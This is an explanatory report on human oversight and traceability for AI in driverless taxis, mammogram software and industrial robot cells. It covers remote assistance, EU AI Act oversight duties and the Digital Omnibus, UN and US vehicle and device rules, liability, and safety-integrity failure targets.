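# Human oversight and traceability for AI in driving, medicine and industrial automation

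## What human oversight and traceability mean in driving, medicine and industry

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person has been given the ability and duty to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Traceability is the ability to find out afterwards what the system did, how people responded, and who made the choices that led to those events. Both matter wherever a wrong output can injure someone, including in automated driving, medical AI and industrial automation.

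Human oversight and traceability both predate AI. Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and factories. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that AI makes this supervision harder, because its outputs are probabilistic and difficult to inspect and because a model's performance can drift after installation. Some laws now require oversight, for example Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, but someone still has to work out who does what, in how much time, and with which records.

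### Three cases

Waymo, a US company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a taxi that reaches roadworks with cones in an odd pattern can send a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker answers after looking at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected. If a street is blocked, the worker can also propose a path. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while switched on, checks the proposal against the scene and can reject it. This is remote assistance, in which the worker gives advice and the ADS keeps control of the driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates.

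Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that the worker's answer reaches the vehicle on average within "a matter of seconds", and that the ADS resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. The company does not intend these requests for avoiding collisions. It says it has never used remote driving, though it has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. According to Tesla's own letter to the senator, its remote staff have more power and may, as a last resort, control a car directly at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the ADS grants access. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

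In a breast clinic, software examines a mammogram and suggests a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. A radiologist looks at the same image and signs the report, which goes into the patient's record. The radiologist has minutes to overrule the suggestion before it affects anyone, and time for a second opinion if the image is hard to interpret. Whether the hospital also keeps the software's suggestion and version number depends on how the system is set up. Without them, nobody can tell later whether the software contributed to a radiologist's mistake. Such mistakes do happen. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which the accuracy of 27 radiologists fell significantly when the software's suggestion was wrong.

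The industrial case is a robot cell, a work area in which a robot arm lifts or welds parts. A camera covers the floor, an image-recognition model detects whether a person is near, and the controller slows or stops the arm if so. Anyone at the cell can press the emergency stop. But a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 centimetres in half a second, so a worker who notices that the model has missed a colleague will often reach the button too late. The colleague's safety then depends on what an engineer decided earlier, namely the distance at which the arm must stop and whether a second device, such as a laser scanner, would stop it regardless of the model. A controller will typically log the stop and the time, but the image that the model misread may be lost unless somebody arranged to keep it.

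### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. For oversight to count as deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

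The EDPS starts from a similar definition but concentrates on real-time oversight, while a person can still act before an output takes effect. It distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which the person improves decisions and is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes. The two overlap heavily but are worth assessing separately, because a person may have full power to change a decision and still fail to notice errors.

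It is doubtful that Waymo's remote workers qualify as overseers under either definition. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They see a vehicle when it sends a request but do not watch it continuously, and the ADS may refuse their suggestions. So they can influence the driving but have no duty to monitor it, and full oversight lies with whoever can restrict or halt the fleet.

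People can exercise oversight at several points, and most working arrangements combine them. A radiologist who signs each report approves every decision, so the system can go no faster than the radiologist. A control-room operator monitors an automated plant and can intervene. This scales better, but it relies on the operator noticing trouble in time.

Setting limits in advance suits cases where nobody could react fast enough. Examples include the stopping distance in the robot cell and a hospital committee's decision to use a tool only for certain groups of patients. Regulators also set limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after incidents that included three of its cars driving into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The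 weakness of this method is that someone has to foresee the danger, and in this case the ban came after the incursions.

Reviewing afterwards comes too late for anyone the system has already hurt, but it is often the only way to see a pattern. A slow decline in a model's accuracy, for example, may be obvious only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight in their framework: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers look at performance over many cases and retrain or redesign; and compliance oversight, meaning the enforcement of regulations and contracts.

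### The usual labels

Much of the literature distinguishes three arrangements: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply these terms to power grids, transport and other infrastructure. In their scheme, a system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it takes a high-impact action. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, and can interrupt it or take back control. A human in command sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which the system operates. They add a fourth mode, out of the loop, for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds.

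Other writers use these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Sharma and Pursiainen would call that person "in the loop". A supplier who promises a "human in command" could therefore mean someone who writes the rules or someone who signs off each output.

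The labels also leave out most of what a hospital or factory needs to know before relying on the arrangement: how long the person has to respond, what they can see, and what the system does if they don't answer. Waymo's taxi fits none of the labels well, because it requests help like a system with a human in the loop but may carry on before the help arrives. Even the radiologist's signature can mislead if the radiologist mostly accepts what the software recommends. When operators do this, the EDPS advises treating the system as though it operated autonomously and overseeing it accordingly.

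### The overseer and the safety specialist

An overseer is a person with a duty to oversee the system, whatever their job title. A safety specialist has a different role and is responsible for the system's safety. In factories, this is often a functional safety manager, who is responsible for the control and protection systems that must work correctly when needed. In hospitals, it may be a clinical safety officer.

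Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. Their framework has a task layer, where a radiologist or emergency doctor uses the software and decides on treatment, and an oversight layer, where a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the model. The layers describe roles, not individuals, so a radiologist who corrects a wrong output and reports the pattern is both a user and an overseer. The senior radiologist and the safety officer need different knowledge to oversee the system, because the first has to recognise missed bleeds and the second has to recognise when the model is failing.

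An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why the distinction matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but hit nobody.

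The wrong reply was an operational failure, and better training or a clearer screen might prevent another. But the car acted on a one-word reply while the stop arms were out, which is a design problem that no remote worker can fix. A month earlier, when a federal inquiry into such incidents was already open, Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March.

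### Records, traceability and explanation

The same incident shows the difference between three things that people often group together as "transparency". One is the operational record, the data stored while the system runs that shows what it sensed, decided and did, and how people responded. Here it includes the prompt, the reply and the car's movements. The school bus had its own cameras, so an investigator can check the operator's data against the bus's footage.

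Process traceability is the ability to follow a requirement or decision through design, testing, approval and later changes, and to see who made each choice. For the Austin car, it would mean finding out who decided that the vehicle should put this question to a person, which tests covered a wrong answer, who approved the release, and what the December recall changed. This information would be in requirements documents, test reports and change logs, not in the video, if the company kept those records in a form that someone can follow.

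An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output, in terms its audience can use. A complete log of events may not explain why the ADS was unsure about a bus with flashing lights, or why it gave the reply more weight than its own cameras. Similarly, Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that, without an expert's manual review of each stop, nobody can say with certainty in every case whether the car needed the remote worker's help to proceed. The log shows that help came and the car moved, but not whether the help caused the car to move.

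### Driving levels and medical advice

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in its standard J3016:

- Level 0: the person drives, and the car may warn or brake briefly.
- Level 1: the car controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, and the person must supervise the whole time.
- Level 3: an ADS performs the whole driving task under set conditions, and a fallback user in the vehicle must take over when it asks.
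- Level 4: an ADS drives under set conditions and brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something fails.
- Level 5: an ADS can do this wherever a human could drive.

Waymo describes its system as Level 4. The levels describe how the driving task is divided between the human and the system, so a buyer or regulator can learn little from a high level about how much a vehicle depends on people elsewhere. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, declined to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles.

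In medicine the main division is between AI that advises a clinician and AI that decides alone. The mammogram software advises, because its output changes nothing until a radiologist acts on it. An automated insulin system doses the patient without anyone approving each dose, so people have to oversee it through limits, alarms and later review. But the EDPS points out that even a recommendation contains a chain of automated steps, such as selecting which data count as relevant, and a clinician who accepts it because a machine made it has in effect let the machine decide.

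### Three features behind the differences

Much of the variation between the industries comes from how long a person has to act, how many people one error can affect, and whether the system has a safe stopped state, meaning it can stop working without causing harm.

| Case | Time available to act | People exposed to one error | Safe stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Often under a second to avoid a collision; seconds for remote advice | Passengers and nearby road users; a software fault recurs across the fleet | Usually, at the roadside; a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard |
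| Mammogram read with AI | Minutes or longer | One patient per reading; a faulty version affects every patient whose image it reads | Yes, if radiologists can read without the software |
| Robot cell | A fraction of a second | The few people within reach of the arm; the same model may run in many cells | Usually, with the arm at rest |

A collision shows the time limit most clearly. The NTSB describes a Waymo car that braked from 17 mph and struck a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph a car covers about 7.6 metres a second. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres, so the car would travel 2.3 metres while a signal went there and back, before the worker had any time to think. Employing more remote workers would not make them a safeguard against the collision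 itself.

Vehicles running the same software share its faults, unlike a bad habit that stays with one driver. In June 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), acknowledged a Waymo recall of up to 3,871 vehicles whose software might let them enter closed freeway construction zones. By the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Forty hospitals using the same radiology model would also share its faults, which may be much harder to see from the outside.

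Stopping is the feature people most often take for granted. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation piled up and slow replies added to the congestion. Waiting was cautious for each car, but together the waiting cars helped to clog the streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some were blocking one another, which is hard to undo if remote assistance treats each car separately. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and paused the service.

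A stopped robot arm is usually harmless, unless it has someone pinned beneath it. Some other industrial and medical systems may have no safe way to stop. Switching off a power grid's automatic control can start the cascading failures that the control is meant to prevent, and a patient whose insulin system shuts down still needs insulin. In such cases, being able to stop the system protects people only if someone or something else is ready to take over its job.

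## Working out which laws apply and whom they make responsible

A company or hospital has to find out which laws cover a product before deciding who should be ready to take over from its AI system, because those laws already assign some of the duties to particular parties. The driverless taxi, the mammogram software and the robot cell fall under three separate bodies of law. In the EU, the AI Act applies as well, but to very different degrees for the three products.

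The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the reach and the timetable of the AI Act in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Articles 14 and 26, which contain the Act's main rules on human oversight, therefore do not yet apply.

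### How product law makes an AI system high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, performance or quality control qualify only if their failure would be dangerous. The camera in the robot cell qualifies because its purpose is to keep the arm away from people. A model that only plans faster movements for the arm has no such purpose, but it would still qualify if a bad plan could swing the arm into a walkway. A supplier therefore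 can't avoid the high-risk category just by describing its product as "optimisation".

Despite the requirement for independent assessment, manufacturers can sometimes assess their own products. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU formally recognises. The Omnibus keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, as long as the manufacturer also applies recognised standards or specifications covering the Act's AI requirements. A buyer of a high-risk system should therefore still ask whether anyone outside the company has examined it.

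Most of the differences between the industries follow from the division of Annex I into two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices. Almost none of these duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, and lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the product law. Vehicles have always been in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there from Section A.

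### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act's main duties fall on the provider and the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For the mammogram software, the manufacturer is normally the provider and the hospital the deployer.

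Article 14 concerns the provider. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
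- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The Article contains no test of how well overseers do any of this and sets no response time, so the robot cell's emergency stop would count as the required button even if workers reach it too late. The Article leaves the engineering to the provider, who must match the measures to the risk, so a regulator could still find that a button alone is inadequate.

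The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

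Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its own staff. If the instructions for the mammogram software require a qualified radiologist to review every result, the hospital must provide enough radiologists and give them time to do so. A contract can settle who pays for training, but it cannot shift the hospital's duty to assign competent people onto the manufacturer.

A deployer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. A hospital that plans to retrain a purchased model on its own scans should first check whether doing so would make it a provider. When a deployer becomes a provider, the Omnibus requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation and information about known limitations and failure modes. The supplier is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product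 into a high-risk system.

### Medical devices stay under the Act

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or above, so an independent body has to assess it. Mammogram software will therefore normally be high-risk, and both Articles will apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the hospital has to follow medical device law, data protection law and national health law.

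By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, specifying where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because Section A laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the manufacturer's oversight duties could become lighter while the hospital's stay the same.

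A bigger exception covers existing products. If a manufacturer lawfully markets the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties do not apply to any unit of that model, including those sold later, unless its design later changes significantly. A private clinic that buys mammogram software in 2029 could therefore have no duties under Article 26 if the software first went on sale in 2027. Manufacturers update software often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but a hospital needs to ask whether a particular product has. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this may include those in public hospitals.

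The classification may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the medical device rules, to move medical devices into Section B as well. The Omnibus did not make this change, but the proposal is worth monitoring for anyone planning for 2028.

### Vehicles answer to type approval

In the EU, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. The AI Act affects this system only indirectly. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The EU expects laws in Section B to incorporate those requirements "in due course", but sets no deadline for vehicles. Article 26 does not apply to a taxi operator's use of the ADS, so the operator's duties come from vehicle approval conditions and national traffic law.

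The more important rules for vehicles now come from the United Nations, whose vehicle standards forum, WP.29, approved the first global regulations for self-driving vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules put the main burden on the manufacturer, which must run an audited safety management system, show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it after sale.

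There are two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records that the responsible committees adopted Regulation No. 185 and established GTR No. 26 at the June session.

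A committee adopted Regulation No. 185, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027, for the members that have not opted out. UN News expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in roughly a month. The GTR has no six-month objection period, but it binds manufacturers only once a country has put it into national law. A country that voted for the GTR must start that process but may still decide against adopting it.

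### Machinery and the dispute over the Omnibus

Machinery has its own EU law, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment. Most of the regulation's duties fall on the manufacturer.

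The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act no longer regulates it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which covers the design and construction of machines. These additions must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as its articles on quality management, provider logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

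That list omits Article 26, which governs the user of the machine and would be out of place in a set of design requirements. As a result, no AI-specific EU rule is due to require a factory to assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the AI in a robot cell. General workplace law still obliges employers to assess risks and train their staff. The Act also still applies directly to AI that manages workers, so Article 26 could apply to a system that allocates shifts or monitors performance in the same factory.

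Machinery manufacturers had asked lawmakers to simplify compliance, arguing that one machine should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules and that the cost of doing so would fall heavily on small firms. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble. Lawmakers largely accepted the argument. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, lists "no overlapping rules" for machinery among the results. The measure passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

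In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the change gives up clear, directly applicable requirements for a regime whose details do not yet exist. They add that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the Omnibus's preamble does list three provisions that let manufacturers cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality systems. But those provisions mostly save paperwork. A manufacturer would still have had to meet both sets of requirements, and the Commission's guidelines on combining them are not due until August 2027.

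Their most specific claim is that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The text contradicts this if it means that there are no AI-specific duties at all. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", Annex III contains several:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
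- Where relevant, it must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop them or move them to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run when that function is inactive. This rule is firmer than anything in Article 14. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a legislative summary, adds that safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning need third-party assessment.

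The unions are right, however, that the AI Act covers some matters that Annex III does not. Ståhl and Romani name data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. Annex III deals with cybersecurity by requiring protection against corrupted software and foreseeable malicious attacks. But it has no counterpart to the Act's rules on training data and bias, and it does not mention automation bias. In Ståhl and Romani's example, a forklift's AI fails to detect a colleague, the emergency brake does not engage, and no record exists to show the driver or a safety representative why. Annex III may require such a record, but only so that the manufacturer can prove conformity when a national authority asks. It gives the driver and the representative no right to see it.

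The term "self-evolving" leaves another gap. If the supplier of the robot-cell camera trains its model once and freezes it before installation, the supplier could argue that the model does not evolve and that the duties listed above therefore do not apply. The model might also fall outside the requirements the Commission has yet to write, because these will cover only high-risk AI, and high-risk status depends on independent assessment. Another entry in the Machinery Regulation might still require that assessment. The manufacturer should settle the point early and record its reasoning.

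The unions describe two years of limbo, but the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to machinery when the Omnibus removed them, and under the new timetable they would not have started until August 2028. Compared with the rules for other Section A products, workers will lose protection only if the Commission misses its deadline or dilutes the requirements. In the meantime, machines that meet the AI Act's harmonised standards count as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, but the Omnibus cites delays in preparing those standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advised manufacturers in May to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

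### The United States divides the work by agency

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk regime, so the regulator depends largely on the industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device and deals mainly with its manufacturer. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammogram tool remains a device. Federal device law leaves the practice of medicine to the states, which license radiologists, and so does not impose a general duty on hospitals to appoint overseers, as Article 26 of the AI Act does.

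NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, whereas European law requires prior approval. The states control licensing, traffic rules and, in many cases, permits for driverless operation. California could therefore bar Waymo from its freeways while the same cars remained legal under federal law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

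In factories, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) puts the main duty on the employer, who must guard machines and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA does not approve robots before sale. Responsibility for the robot cell therefore starts with the company that built it under EU law and with the company that runs it under US law. A manufacturer that sells in both markets can't assume that anyone else has assessed a cell's safety before its American customers receive it.

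### Who is liable after an injury

Having a regulatory duty is different from having to pay compensation or face prosecution. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is unusual in dividing responsibility for driving explicitly. It creates three roles:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.
- A licensed operator is responsible for overseeing journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive.
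- The user-in-charge, who corresponds to the fallback user, is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives while the ADS is on.

The user-in-charge must still take over when the vehicle issues a proper request, and keeps other duties, such as insuring it. In a case like the Austin school bus, the British scheme would probably make the authorised entity responsible for the car's decision to pass and the licensed operator responsible for the remote worker's training and supervision. Under a 2018 act, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The government has aimed to have the full 2024 scheme running in the second half of 2027.

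The EU has concentrated on the manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer may also be liable for defects that arise after sale from its updates or the system's continued learning.

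Classification also affects these claims, because a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Until the AI Act's duties start to apply, a claimant cannot use a breach of its Article 14 to trigger this presumption and has to rely on the product law already in force.

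The directive does not cover careless use. National law still governs such claims against a hospital or factory, and the Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier. In most US states, workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault but largely prevents them from suing their employer, so a lawsuit over a robot will usually be against its manufacturer or installer.

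Clinicians remain liable for professional negligence. Courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would, and a software recommendation is one of the circumstances they consider. A radiologist who signs a report cannot pass responsibility for it to the software, although the hospital may have to pay as the employer and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. A patient could complain that the radiologist followed a bad suggestion or ignored a good one. Courts have issued few judgments on this so far, and until there are more, the radiologist's best protection is probably to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software, particularly when its suggestion was surprising.

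| Product and place | Main law | Who holds the duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Type-approval law; UN Regulation No. 185 if adopted | Manufacturer | Type approval now; No. 185 from the end of January 2027 at the earliest; no deadline for adding AI Act requirements |
| Driverless vehicle, Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised entity, licensed operator, user-in-charge | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
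| Driverless vehicle, US | Federal safety standards; state traffic and permit rules | Manufacturer and permit holder | Now |
| Medical AI, EU | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act | Manufacturer as provider; hospital as deployer | Device law now; AI Act from 2 August 2028, with exceptions for older models |
| Medical AI, US | FDA device law; state professional rules | Manufacturer; clinician | Now |
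| Machinery with AI, EU | Machinery Regulation; workplace safety law | Manufacturer; employer | Regulation from 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery with AI, US | OSHA rules | Employer | Now |
| Compensation for defective products, EU | Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

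## Setting how much error each industry will accept

Most of these laws do not specify how often a product may fail, so engineers, regulators and doctors have to decide. The three industries measure errors differently. Industrial engineers count dangerous failures per hour or per emergency. Vehicle regulators compare an automated driver with a human one, usually by harm per mile. Medical regulators count wrong results per patient and weigh them against the benefit of the test. The limit they choose affects oversight, because a person or another safeguard has to handle the remaining risk.

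### Failures per hour in industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The limit each SIL sets depends on how often the function has to act. A shut-off valve on a fuel tank, for example, may act less than once a year. In this low-demand mode, the SIL limits the probability that the valve fails when it is needed. For a function that acts more often, or continuously, the SIL limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Machine builders often use another scale, the performance levels a to e of ISO 13849.

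| SIL | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Matching performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

The low-demand bands match those published by Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, and the performance levels follow ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry's association. Level a, at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, is too weak for any SIL. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a different limit for SIL 4 in low demand, 10⁻⁶. That page was written when parts of the standard were still in draft.

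The robot cell's camera acts many times a day, so the hourly limits apply. At performance level d, a common target for robots, it must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. If workers approach the arm ten times an hour, the camera can miss no more than one approach in ten million. A model that detects 99.9% of approaches would miss one every 100 hours.

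To choose the required level, the designer considers how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. ZVEI advises designers to count on escape only where it is realistic. Under the draft scoring in its guide, designers assume a worker cannot avoid a part that moves faster than a metre a second and leaves less than a second to react.

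### What an operator adds to the calculation

In process plants, engineers often use layers-of-protection analysis to decide which safety integrity level (SIL) a safety function needs. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that investigators called for common methods of assessing integrity levels after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

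The following example uses invented but plausible figures for a fuel tank whose filling is under automatic control.

| Event | Assumed value | Rate up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| The control system starts to overfill the tank | 0.2 a year | Once in 5 years |
| The operator fails to act on the alarm | 0.1 | Once in 50 years |
| A separate SIL 2 shut-off fails | 0.005 | Once in 10,000 years |
| The spill ignites and kills someone | 0.1 | Once in 100,000 years |

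Suppose the company has decided to accept one fatal accident in 100,000 years from this cause, and the design just meets that target. If the company then removes the operator, the rate rises to one in 10,000 years. To get back to the target, the shut-off could fail no more than 0.0005 of the time, which means replacing a SIL 2 function with a SIL 3 one.

In HSE's guidance, 0.1 is the usual assumption for the operator, even in a well-designed system. A company might justify 0.01 if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly checks that these still work. But once it claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk, the alarm system, including the operator, becomes a safety system that needs SIL 1 or 2. The operator then needs a simple written response to each such alarm, and the company must verify the workload it has assumed. A supplier who argues that "an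 operator supervises the AI" can therefore normally claim at most a tenfold reduction in the accident rate.

Even that credit depends on the layers failing independently. If the control system and the alarm rely on the same gauge, both fail when it sticks. This happened at Buncefield, where the alarm did not sound while the tank overflowed. Similarly, an operator who sees only an AI model's interpretation of a scene can't spot a person the model has missed, because that person won't appear on the screen.

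### How car engineers treat faults and other hazards

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. An engineer rates each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how likely the driver or other road users are to avoid harm.

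That last rating makes the safety requirement depend partly on the driver. For a fault that could kill someone in everyday traffic, the function needs ASIL B if at least 99% of drivers could cope with the fault, and ASIL D if fewer than 90% could. The target for D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour, a tenth of the figure for B. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake, so the same fault may move from B to D, just as the fuel tank needed a better shut-off without its operator.

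A car can also be dangerous when every part is working. Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes concerned how the software handled the road, not a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Developers must address known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. The standard sets no failure rate, so each developer has to choose a criterion and justify it.

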